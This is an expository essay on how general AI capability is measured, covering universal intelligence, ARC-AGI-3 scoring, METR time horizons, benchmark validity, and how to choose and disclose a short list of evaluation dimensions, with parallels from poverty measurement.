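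A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter describe an elaborate world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its weight is low because its program is long.

#### Why nobody can compute it exactly

To be sure of K, a researcher would have to rule out every shorter program. Running them all doesn't work, because some never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones. A program that has been running for a year might still finish and describe the environment in fewer bits. Researchers can therefore find upper limits for K and lower them, but they have no general way of knowing when they have reached the true value.

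The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter assume a *reference machine*, a universal computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program's length, because the new machine can run a program that simulates the old one. They expect this number to be small for reasonable machines. However, each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so 10 extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024.

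In the three-environment example, a machine with the rules of chess built in might need only 2 bits to describe chess, and 4 and 6 bits to describe the other environments. The chess specialist would then score 0.25, the simple learner 0.061 and the learner with memory 0.070. This change of machine moves the specialist from last place to first, although no agent's behavior has changed.

Bill Hibbard showed in 2009 that the measure is biased unless the choice of reference machine is constrained. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable agent, some reference machine gives it nearly the highest possible score. The shortest programs on such a machine describe a world that rewards whatever the agent would have done anyway and gives no reward after any other action. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective,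 even though Hutter had helped invent it. The formula uses no human results, but a person still has to decide which reference machine is reasonable.

#### Tests that approximate the formula

Researchers developed universal tests partly because IQ tests had failed on machines. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes a 2003 experiment in which Sanghi and Dowe had simple programs take IQ tests. The programs scored about as well as a person would, though they had nothing like a person's intelligence.

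In 2010 José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an "anytime" test, which an evaluator can stop at any moment for a rough result or continue for a better one. The environments become more complex when the agent does well and simpler when it does badly. The test replaces Kolmogorov complexity (K) with a version that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. It also balances the rewards so that random behavior earns zero on average. When researchers tried a prototype in 2011, people scored about the same as Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns from rewards. People have much broader abilities than Q-learning, so the prototype evidently missed a lot of what makes them intelligent.

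*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) randomly samples programs that describe environments. If a coin toss determines each bit of a program, any particular 10-bit program comes up once in 1,024 attempts on average. Simple environments therefore appear more often, so a plain average of the agent's rewards has roughly the right weights without requiring K to be calculated. The weights aren't exact because an environment described by several programs gets their combined weight. The test also needs a time limit for each program, and its results apply only to the simple reference machine that Legg and Veness chose.

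Another approach measures the difficulty of each task. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, defines difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find an acceptable solution, including the steps for trying out and checking candidates. If there are 1,024 candidates and each takes 1,024 steps to check, the search takes about a million steps, or 2^20, so the difficulty is 20. The calculation doesn't use anyone's test results, and it can apply to Talon, a dolphin in Florida that learned to choose the panel with fewer dots, as well as to a child or a program doing the same task. An evaluator still has to decide which solutions are acceptable, and it is hard to see how anyone could count the steps needed to find a good solution to a task like drafting a contract.

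### Learning efficiency and ARC-AGI-3

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a particular task without making it better at anything else. If one player masters an unfamiliar game in 10 rounds and another needs 10 million, they end up equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently. Chollet defined intelligence as this efficiency. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average over many tasks of

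generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how much a task differs from what the system has practiced. Priors are what the system knows from the start, and experience is what it has been exposed to since. Chollet's full formalism defines these quantities using the lengths of shortest programs, so it can't be computed exactly either.

Chollet's ARC puzzles make the idea testable by limiting the knowledge a task requires. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the newest version, describes games that rely only on concepts people acquire very early, such as objects, basic geometry, gravity and the idea that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells, has a few buttons, and must discover the rules and the goal.

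#### The score

The benchmark replaces priors and experience with something much easier to count, the number of actions a player takes. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the system's number of actions, then

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The paper's text gives 115% as the maximum for a level, although the printed formula allows 132%.) Unfinished levels score zero. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the system finished. The final score is the average over all games.

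Here are two imaginary systems playing a game with five levels.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Levels finished | First three | All five |
| Actions compared with the human baseline | Same number | Twice as many |
| Score for each finished level | 100% | 25% |
| Score for the game | 40% | 25% |

System A scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%, although it never finishes the game. System B wins but scores 25%. This ranking makes sense if intelligence is efficiency, but anyone who wants to know whether a system can complete a task would probably prefer B.

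#### Human players set the standard

To calibrate the games, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play 414 candidate games at a test center in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two people completed each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

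The baseline for each level is the "upper-median" number of actions among the people who finished it. If four or five people finished, the baseline is the third-best result. A person who needed 40% more actions than the baseline would score 51% for the level, so a score of 100% corresponds to a fairly strong player. People who gave up don't affect the baseline, but they affect which games the foundation keeps.

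The human baseline also limits the maximum score. The score for each game is capped at 100%, so a system that consistently needs half as many actions as the baseline gets the same final score as one that only matches it. The universal intelligence measure has no cap at the human level.

#### From under 1% to 100%

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest official score of the leading models, at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% even with the standard harness. In December, about nine months after the benchmark's release, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the provider adapter.

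This is strong evidence that models have become much better at learning unfamiliar games. It is weaker evidence of efficiency in Chollet's sense, because the score ignores most of the resources a system uses. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the score counts only actions in the game, not internal computation. The score also ignores training, even though a model may have practiced on millions of similar puzzles, which Chollet's definition would count as experience.

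The foundation suspects that this kind of practice inflated scores on its earlier benchmarks. Those puzzles encode colors as numbers, and Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers to the right colors even though its instructions didn't include the code or mention ARC-AGI. For the new benchmark, the foundation keeps 110 games private, designs them to differ from the 25 public ones, and excludes public-game scores from its official leaderboard. These precautions make memorization much less useful, but they don't measure how much relevant experience a model has had.

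### Task length in human working time

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% *time horizon*, the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the system succeeds, it usually works several times faster than the expert.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

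1. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one hour and four hours average to two.
2. The AI system attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time.
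4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon.

The curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time in minutes. α reflects the system's ability, and β determines how quickly its chances fall each time the task length doubles. At 50% the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β. For an imaginary system with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, log₂ t is 7, which gives a horizon of 2^7, or 128 minutes.

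| Human time for the task | System's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 24% |
| 40 hours | 7% |

The same system's 80% horizon is 26 minutes, and its 99% horizon is 38 seconds. METR also reports 80% horizons, but not 99% horizons, because measuring those would require many more very short tasks.

Time-horizon estimation is a form of item response theory that uses the time a task takes humans as the measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, contrast it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many more benchmarks but has no external unit like human time. Almost everyone has an idea of what an eight-hour task is, so a time horizon needs less explanation than an index value of 150.

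#### The newest estimates

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that this already looked too low by March. On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure." Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

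| System | Approximate 50% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| o3 | 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | One work week | Faisal |

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year at the earlier rate and about 10-fold at the newer one.

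#### How exact the horizons are

The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. If METR's professionals all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be double its correct value, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with several treatments of the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons changed a lot. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could become anything from 17 to 92 hours.

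METR's averages also leave out failed human attempts. If three people finish a task in two hours each and two others give up after eight, METR's average is two hours, although the task is clearly harder than that suggests. ErnestScribbler took failures into account and found horizons 28% to 47% longer, but couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which could also distort the growth rate.

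Random errors in the human times have the opposite effect for the best models, lengthening their estimated 50% horizons. The errors mix easy and hard tasks at the same recorded length, which flattens the curve of success rate against task length. A flatter curve falls to 80% at a shorter task length but to 50% at a longer one. In a March research note, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this could shorten the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but could not rule out no change or a reduction as large as 60%.

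Working time is a ratio scale, but equal ratios of time don't represent equal gains in AI capability either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

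The professionals also know little about the project before they start. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, so a two-hour task in its collection might take an experienced employee much less time. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a system can do what someone who knows the job does in a day.

#### When people can't provide the time

In January METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. Even 31 long tasks were soon too few, and the estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a system succeeds at nearly every task, the data contain few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. In May METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

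Adding longer tasks takes many hours of skilled work. With four attempts per task, 30 tasks of 40 hours each would require 4,800 hours, more than two years for one person working full time. Many of those attempts would probably fail and provide no usable time. METR had no valid human times for 29% of the 228 tasks and used expert estimates instead. Cotra notes that such estimates are more common for long tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

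For the longest tasks, a human completion time may not exist. Mathematicians had tried for decades to prove the cycle double cover conjecture before GPT-5.6 Sol proved it, so there was no successful human attempt to time. An expert could guess how long a person would eventually have needed, but nobody could check the guess. Evaluators could also train an AI judge on tasks with known human times and have it rate longer ones, but its ratings would extend the scale beyond the range people had tested.

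Some tasks have a human completion time but can't be scored automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November report included several tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For tasks like these, people provide the completion times and also judge the results, so a system's time horizon depends partly on who the judges are.

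### What a single number can't diagnose

A single scale makes it easy to compare systems that have little in common. Universal intelligence could in principle rank a chess program, a dolphin and a person. Time horizons let METR put models from 2019 and 2026 on the same chart, although no single task could distinguish between all of them. A profile with ten dimensions often can't rank two systems, because each may be ahead on some dimensions. A single scale avoids this by fixing in advance how much everything counts, through program lengths, level weights or the choice of tasks.

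Those choices can hide very large differences between types of task. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports horizons for mathematics similar to those for software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that require vision. With that gap, a model with a 40-hour software horizon would have a visual horizon of 24 minutes to an hour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

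The cause of a low score is also hard to identify. On one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, while on another game it scored 0% both ways. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes from such results that perceiving the grid isn't what limits models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues instead that perception matters more than planning. The Duke harness let the model write programs to search and transform its record of the game, which could have compensated for poor perception, poor memory or both. The overall score can't settle the question, but separate tests of perception, memory and planning could help.

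METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, so if only length mattered, it should have succeeded about half the time on each task of roughly that length. Instead, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This suggests that something other than length made most of these tasks consistently easy or consistently impossible for GPT-5, and identifying it requires a measure with more than one dimension.

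## Testing whether a short list of dimensions is informative

Measuring several dimensions costs more than measuring one, because each needs its own tasks and, under DeepMind's protocol, its own human results for comparison. Existing lists range from a single factor to ADeLe's 18 demand scales. A dimension should pass four tests to earn a place on a short list:

- *Distinctness.* Its scores tell evaluators something that scores on the other dimensions don't.
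- *Construct validity.* Its tasks measure the capability it is named after.
- *Prediction.* Knowing a system's level on it improves forecasts for tasks and systems that played no part in drawing up the list.
- *Relevance.* It could change a decision that someone has specified in advance.

A dimension can pass some of these tests and fail others. Shoe size is easy to measure and quite distinct from vocabulary, but among adults it won't help a university predict exam results.

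### Telling capabilities apart

Benchmark scores give little support for treating reasoning and knowledge as separate dimensions, though most lists do. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen covered four capabilities, and the other 39 covered safety topics such as bias. They dropped eight benchmarks that had saturated or had formatting problems, then checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks with different labels. Capability benchmarks with the same label often didn't, except those for summarization.

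A second analysis used the AIs' answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted two statistical models, one with a single ability for each AI and one with a separate ability for each benchmark. If the second model predicts held-out answers better, the benchmarks probably measure different things. The gains in this table use the same scale as ADeLe's forecasts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

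| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from using two abilities |
|---|---|
| Both labeled knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both labeled reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Two reasoning benchmarks differed from each other slightly more than a reasoning benchmark differed from a knowledge benchmark. The last row shows that the method can find a larger difference. It compares refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model declines harmful requests, with over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether it wrongly declines harmless ones. Models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. However, the single-ability model can't represent a trait that improves one score and worsens the other, so general caution alone might also produce the 0.062 in that row.

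These results don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same capability. Desai and colleagues point out that they did not remove the effect of general ability, which could make all the rankings look alike. They also used only single-turn benchmarks that a program could score, so they couldn't test planning over long projects. Researchers can also tell capabilities apart by changing a system and seeing which ones improve. In ADeLe's profiles, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while training models to reason at length improved their logic. If developers can raise one capability much more than another, the two should have separate scores, even if both have usually risen together.

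### Benchmarks that measure something else

A list of sensible dimensions can still be uninformative if the tests are poor. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks presented at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed 46,114 papers to 445 using keywords, GPT-4o mini and human reviewers. Twenty-nine specialists then recorded how each paper defined what it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and defended its conclusions.

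| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared their benchmark with others of the same kind | 35.2% |
| Included a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of contested concepts. About 61% of the benchmarks treated what they measured as a combination of several abilities. A single score on such a benchmark can't show which ability a model lacks. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each ability separately.

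GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems. Its makers say the problems require reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but solving them also takes arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from a weakness in any of the three. The reviewers suggest rating how much of each skill every problem needs, as ADeLe does, and letting a program do the arithmetic. They also cite AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to be easy to work with, so a high score doesn't show that a model can solve the same problems with awkward numbers.

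The percentages are approximate. When two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference, including some of the best known. But only very large errors would change the finding that few benchmark makers test whether differences between models could be due to chance.

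The later work by Desai and colleagues compares benchmark results directly and finds that a test's format can influence model rankings more than its subject does. They tried to predict how similarly each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks would rank the models, based on whether the pair shared a format or a subject. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a subject (0.275 compared with 0.138). When they classified format only by whether another language model graded the test, sharing a subject no longer helped the prediction. For example, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests graded by a language model.

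Sometimes a benchmark's label is misleading. BBQ is meant to detect social bias. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. An evaluator who used BBQ for a "fairness" dimension would partly be counting reasoning twice.

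### Choosing three dimensions out of five

Suppose a company wants to predict whether AI systems will complete its office tasks. It has five candidate dimensions but can measure only three. It trains a forecaster on past results, then tests it on 1,000 new combinations of systems and tasks. Always predicting success, which requires no knowledge of the systems, would be right 55% of the time. These numbers are invented.

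| Candidate | Accuracy alone | Added to reasoning | Added to reasoning and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 70% | – | – |
| Mathematics | 69% | 71% | 77% |
| Planning | 64% | 76% | – |
| Vision | 60% | 75% | 81% |
| Long-term memory | 55% | 70% | 76% |

Reasoning is the best single predictor, so the company starts with it. Adding planning then improves accuracy the most, by six points, and adding vision improves it by another five. Predictions from these three dimensions are right 81% of the time, compared with 82% for all five candidates.

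If the company had picked the three candidates with the best scores in the first column, it would have chosen mathematics instead of vision and reached only 77%. Mathematics predicts well on its own mostly because systems that are good at it are also good at reasoning. Dimensions should therefore be chosen by how much each adds to the others.

Adding one dimension at a time can miss a good combination, but five candidates give only ten possible sets of three, so the company can try them all. Chance is a bigger problem. With 1,000 independent predictions, an accuracy of around 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so reasoning's one-point lead over mathematics is very weak evidence that it predicts better. With a different sample, the procedure might have selected mathematics instead of reasoning.

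The 81% is also probably too high, because the company chose the list that happened to do best on those 1,000 cases. The company needs to test the list on new cases, with systems and tasks it did not use to train the forecaster or choose the dimensions.

### What ADeLe loses with fewer dimensions

The Nature supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* makes this kind of comparison with real data. The researchers retrained ADeLe's forecasters on shorter lists and tried three rival ways of describing a question:

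- *Bloom's taxonomy*, from education, has six levels of learning: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation.
- *Miller and Tang's categories* describe how people use language models: summarizing, technical help, reviewing work, structuring data, generating content and finding information.
- *Generic difficulty* is GPT-4o's answer when asked how hard a question is on a scale from 1 to 5.

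The scores are averages over the same 15 models as before, on the same scale.

| Information given to the forecaster | New questions, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demands and unguessability | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| Eleven broad dimensions | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| Six selected dimensions | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Bloom's taxonomy and generic difficulty | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |
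| Miller and Tang's categories and generic difficulty | 0.757 | 0.723 | 0.711 |
| Generic difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Bloom's taxonomy | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |
| Miller and Tang's categories | 0.659 | 0.594 | 0.558 |

(The supplement's captions appear to swap new tasks and new benchmarks for the rival descriptions. The columns here follow its other tables.)

The eleven broad dimensions come from merging related scales. For example, the highest of a question's three metacognition levels stands for all three. Zhou and colleagues selected the six dimensions by shuffling the values of one dimension at a time and measuring how much worse the forecasts became. The six are knowing what one knows, unguessability, knowledge of the formal sciences, forming concepts, logical reasoning and spotting relevant information.

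Removing 13 of the 19 inputs therefore lowered the score on new benchmarks by only 0.005. For o1, the strongest model in the study, forecasts from the six remaining dimensions scored higher on new benchmarks than forecasts from the full set had in the preprint (0.737 compared with 0.710). Extra dimensions can make forecasts worse if the forecaster learns patterns that hold only for the benchmarks in its training data. According to the supplement, this kind of overfitting may be why its forecasts stopped improving after about eight dimensions.

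The comparison probably overstates slightly how informative the six dimensions are. Zhou and colleagues chose them using forecasters trained on questions from all 20 benchmarks, so the benchmarks later treated as new had already influenced the choice. Each forecaster was also trained on answers from the model it predicted. The study therefore tests the list on new tasks but not on new systems, and an evaluator of the next proto-AGI would need a test on new systems.

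On new benchmarks, a single generic difficulty rating per question achieves about four-fifths of the full list's improvement over guessing. The comparison gives ADeLe a slight advantage, because its list also includes atypicality, volume and unguessability, which aren't capabilities. Without those three, ADeLe scores 0.731 on new benchmarks, and its lead over generic difficulty shrinks from 0.048 to 0.032. ADeLe still predicts better, and a difficulty rating doesn't show why a system will fail. But someone who only wants to know which questions a system will get wrong may not need a profile.

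The other two alternatives do much worse, probably because they were designed for different purposes. Knowing that a user wants a summary is little help in predicting whether the text is a children's story or a patent. Bloom's levels better describe the kind of thinking involved, but a question that requires only recall can still be very hard if the fact is obscure.

### Where prediction misleads

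A dimension can improve predictive accuracy without being a capability. A forecaster given only a question's atypicality, volume and unguessability scored 0.742 on familiar tasks, higher than the score for generic difficulty. The forecaster needs information about how easy a question is to guess, but that belongs in the description of the test, since systems don't have a level of unguessability.

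It can also underrate a capability that the questions rarely require, such as modeling other minds, which ranked last of the 19 dimensions in importance. Zhou and colleagues say that weak correlations with success are no reason to remove such dimensions. The ranking could be very different for questions about negotiations and family arguments.

A short list of dimensions fitted to one company's models could also fail on another's, because a dimension's importance can vary between models. Logical reasoning was the second most important input for predicting the Llama models and the fifth for OpenAI's, but it wasn't in the top ten for the small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Spatial reasoning was fifth for those small models but outside the top ten for Llama.

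#### A capability that every system lacks

Long-term memory added nothing in the office example. Suppose this is because every system scored zero on it, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did on the storage of new memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. A simple forecaster might calculate the log-odds of success from a system's levels of reasoning (R), planning (P) and memory (M):

log-odds = b + w₁R + w₂P + w₃M

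The weight w₃ determines how much memory matters. If M is zero for every system, w₃M is also zero whether w₃ is 0, 1 or 100, so the data fit all these values equally well. The forecaster therefore can't tell whether memory is important.

The value of w₃ starts to affect forecasts when a system with some memory arrives. Suppose the system's other levels give it a 50% chance of completing a task, and its memory level is 2. Its forecast chance is still 50% if w₃ is 0, but 88% if w₃ is 1. The company can't tell from past results which forecast to believe, even though memory may be what the earlier systems needed to become AGI.

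Evaluators can still get evidence by varying the tasks. They could give systems a customer's address and ask for it later in the same conversation, then ask again a week later in a new conversation, with no notes available. If every system succeeds the first time and fails the second, memory explains the difference between the tasks, though not any difference between the systems. A demand scale can capture this, because the forecaster will learn that systems fail tasks with a high memory demand. ADeLe's collection has no long projects, so it can't supply this evidence.

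A short list chosen because it predicts well should therefore come with a second list of capabilities that the available data couldn't test. A capability belongs on the second list if there is a good argument that important tasks require it. The argument may come from an experiment like the one with the address, from people who have lost the capability, or from the evaluator's definition of AGI.

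### Deciding what the list is for

Definitions of AGI differ partly because people disagree about which abilities are worth having. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes behavior and judges it. Health is another example. To call someone healthy is to describe the state of their body and also to say that this state is good. On this view, anyone who defines AGI has to make value judgments, and the paper identifies several in existing definitions:

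- OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work, which gives less importance to unpaid work. The entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman and the writer Michael Bhaskar proposed a narrower test, in which a machine has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months.
- DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* leaves out physical tasks. The "coffee test" of Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to enter an average American home and make coffee.
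- Some definitions require human-like inner processes, such as consciousness, while others consider only what a system achieves.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that researchers often present these choices as technical decisions, though they don't regard the choices themselves as mistakes. DeepMind, for instance, presents its framework as a common language for comparing systems, but also argues that tests should cover things people value beyond money.

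Only part of the list is a matter of opinion. A hospital and a bank may want to predict different outcomes, and no experiment can determine which outcome is more important. But once each has chosen an outcome, whether planning scores predict it is a factual question. Values also affect how much each kind of mistake matters. If failing to notice a patient's distress is much worse than a spelling error, the hospital should measure social understanding even if doing so makes its predictions only half a point more accurate overall.

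#### Lessons from measuring poverty

Economists who measure poverty also have to choose a few dimensions from an open-ended set. Many of them follow Amartya Sen in treating poverty as a lack of *capabilities*, which in this field means the things a person is actually able to do and be, such as eating well or taking part in politics. Alkire (2008), in *Choosing Dimensions*, found that most researchers chose dimensions without explaining how, and identified five methods that they used alone or in combination. The AI examples in this table are only rough counterparts to these methods.

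| Method | Weakness, according to Alkire | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Use existing data | Ignores what people value | Factor analysis of benchmark scores |
| Start from a theory or assumptions | The assumptions may be wrong | The ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Adopt a list that many people have agreed on | May hide conflict or be hard to change | The OECD's indicators, although specialists wrote them |
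| Let the people affected decide in continuing discussions | Powerful people may dominate, and results are hard to compare between places | The participatory approach that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues favor |
| Study people's values through surveys and behavior | People can't object to the researchers' conclusions | Surveys of what people want AI systems to do |

Alkire thinks convenience is a good enough reason for choosing dimensions for some purposes. Two economists tried out their formula for a poverty index on Brazilian data with just two dimensions, income and education. That was fine because they were testing the formula and made no recommendations about poverty in Brazil. The same two dimensions would be a poor basis for deciding where to build clinics.

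The United Nations' Human Development Index also uses a short list of dimensions, namely income, basic education and a long life. Its makers chose these because they needed data that were comparable across most countries and wanted an index that people could easily understand. They stated these reasons openly and argued that nearly everyone values the three things, so critics could and did dispute their reasoning. The index could be useful without anyone believing that human development consists of only three things.

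These cases show that a list can be justified without being complete. Its makers have to show that it is good enough for a stated purpose despite what it omits. A company choosing software for one-day office tasks may reasonably leave out long-term memory, but a company choosing an AI assistant to use for a year can't, even if both are comparing the same systems.

#### Sen and Nussbaum on fixed lists

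If lists depend on their purpose, anyone can choose a purpose that makes their favorite list look good. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised a similar objection to Sen, who refused to endorse a definite list of capabilities. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (Nussbaum, 2003), she argues that a theory of justice needs specific content to be useful for criticizing a society. She thinks an appeal to freedom in general is not enough, because some freedoms are trivial and others are harmful. Her list has ten items, including health, bodily integrity, practical reason, play and control over one's environment.

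One of her examples also applies to choosing a measure. Motorcyclists might pay a lot for the right to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. Ranking freedoms by how much people would pay for them could therefore make riding without a helmet seem more important than voting. Willingness to pay and predictive accuracy are both easy to compare, but neither is enough on its own to determine what belongs on a list.

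Sen replied that he had nothing against lists, but opposed "a grand mausoleum to one fixed and final list of capabilities," as Alkire quotes him. He gave three main reasons. Different tasks call for different lists; a study of extreme poverty, for example, may need only a few basic capabilities such as being well fed and sheltered. People should be able to discuss what matters to them instead of leaving it to theorists. And a permanent list would rule out learning anything new about what matters.

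According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, Nussbaum calls her list of capabilities open-ended and expects to change it in response to criticism, though some philosophers have read it as definitive. She also leaves its details to each country's citizens, courts and legislature. Sen accepts that researchers have to select capabilities. Their remaining disagreement is about whether a philosopher should propose one list for all countries before their citizens have agreed to it.

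Alkire objects that Sen gives researchers little guidance on how to choose dimensions, and that even a public discussion can produce a bad list. She also objects that Nussbaum's list is the work of one author and is too general for many local projects. She concludes that there should be no single list for every purpose, but that international surveys still need a common one so that their results are comparable.

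That compromise would suit AI evaluation. A small common core would let people compare systems from different companies and years, and each user could add dimensions for a particular decision. Nussbaum's point about criticism also applies here, though her moral argument, which concerns what societies owe people, does not. If a company can choose new dimensions after seeing its model's results, it can find a list on which the model does well. It should commit to a list before testing, even if it expects to improve the list later.

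### What a published list should disclose

Alkire recommends four rules that the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns proposed for researchers who choose capabilities. Researchers should state and defend their list, explain the method that produced it, and include everything important. They should also draw up an ideal list before they consider what they can measure, and publish the two lists separately. Readers can then see when something was left out for lack of data rather than because it was judged unimportant. The requirement to include everything important applies to the ideal list, so the list of what researchers measure can still be short.

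Bean and colleagues set similar requirements in their checklist for benchmarks. They ask authors to define what they measure, acknowledge the aspects they exclude and discuss the limits of their design. They also suggest publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each skipped item.

The preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* already discloses part of this. Its capabilities come from an earlier set of 14, which drew on human psychology, animal research and AI. The researchers kept seven that apply to language models, dropped others such as auditory processing, and split some of the seven into narrower scales. Readers can therefore see that hearing was left out because of the kind of system being tested, and that its absence doesn't mean AGI could do without it.

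For the invented list of reasoning, planning and vision, a full disclosure might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To predict which systems will complete this company's office tasks that take up to a day |
| Selection rule | The best three of five candidates by accuracy on 1,000 new cases, with the final accuracy measured on further systems and tasks |
| Known omissions | Mathematics, because it added only one point; long-term memory, because every system scored zero and the data couldn't show its importance; social and physical abilities, because nobody tested them |
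| Conclusions it can't support | That a system is AGI or a certain percentage of the way there; that it could do an office job for a year; that it will do equally well at another company |

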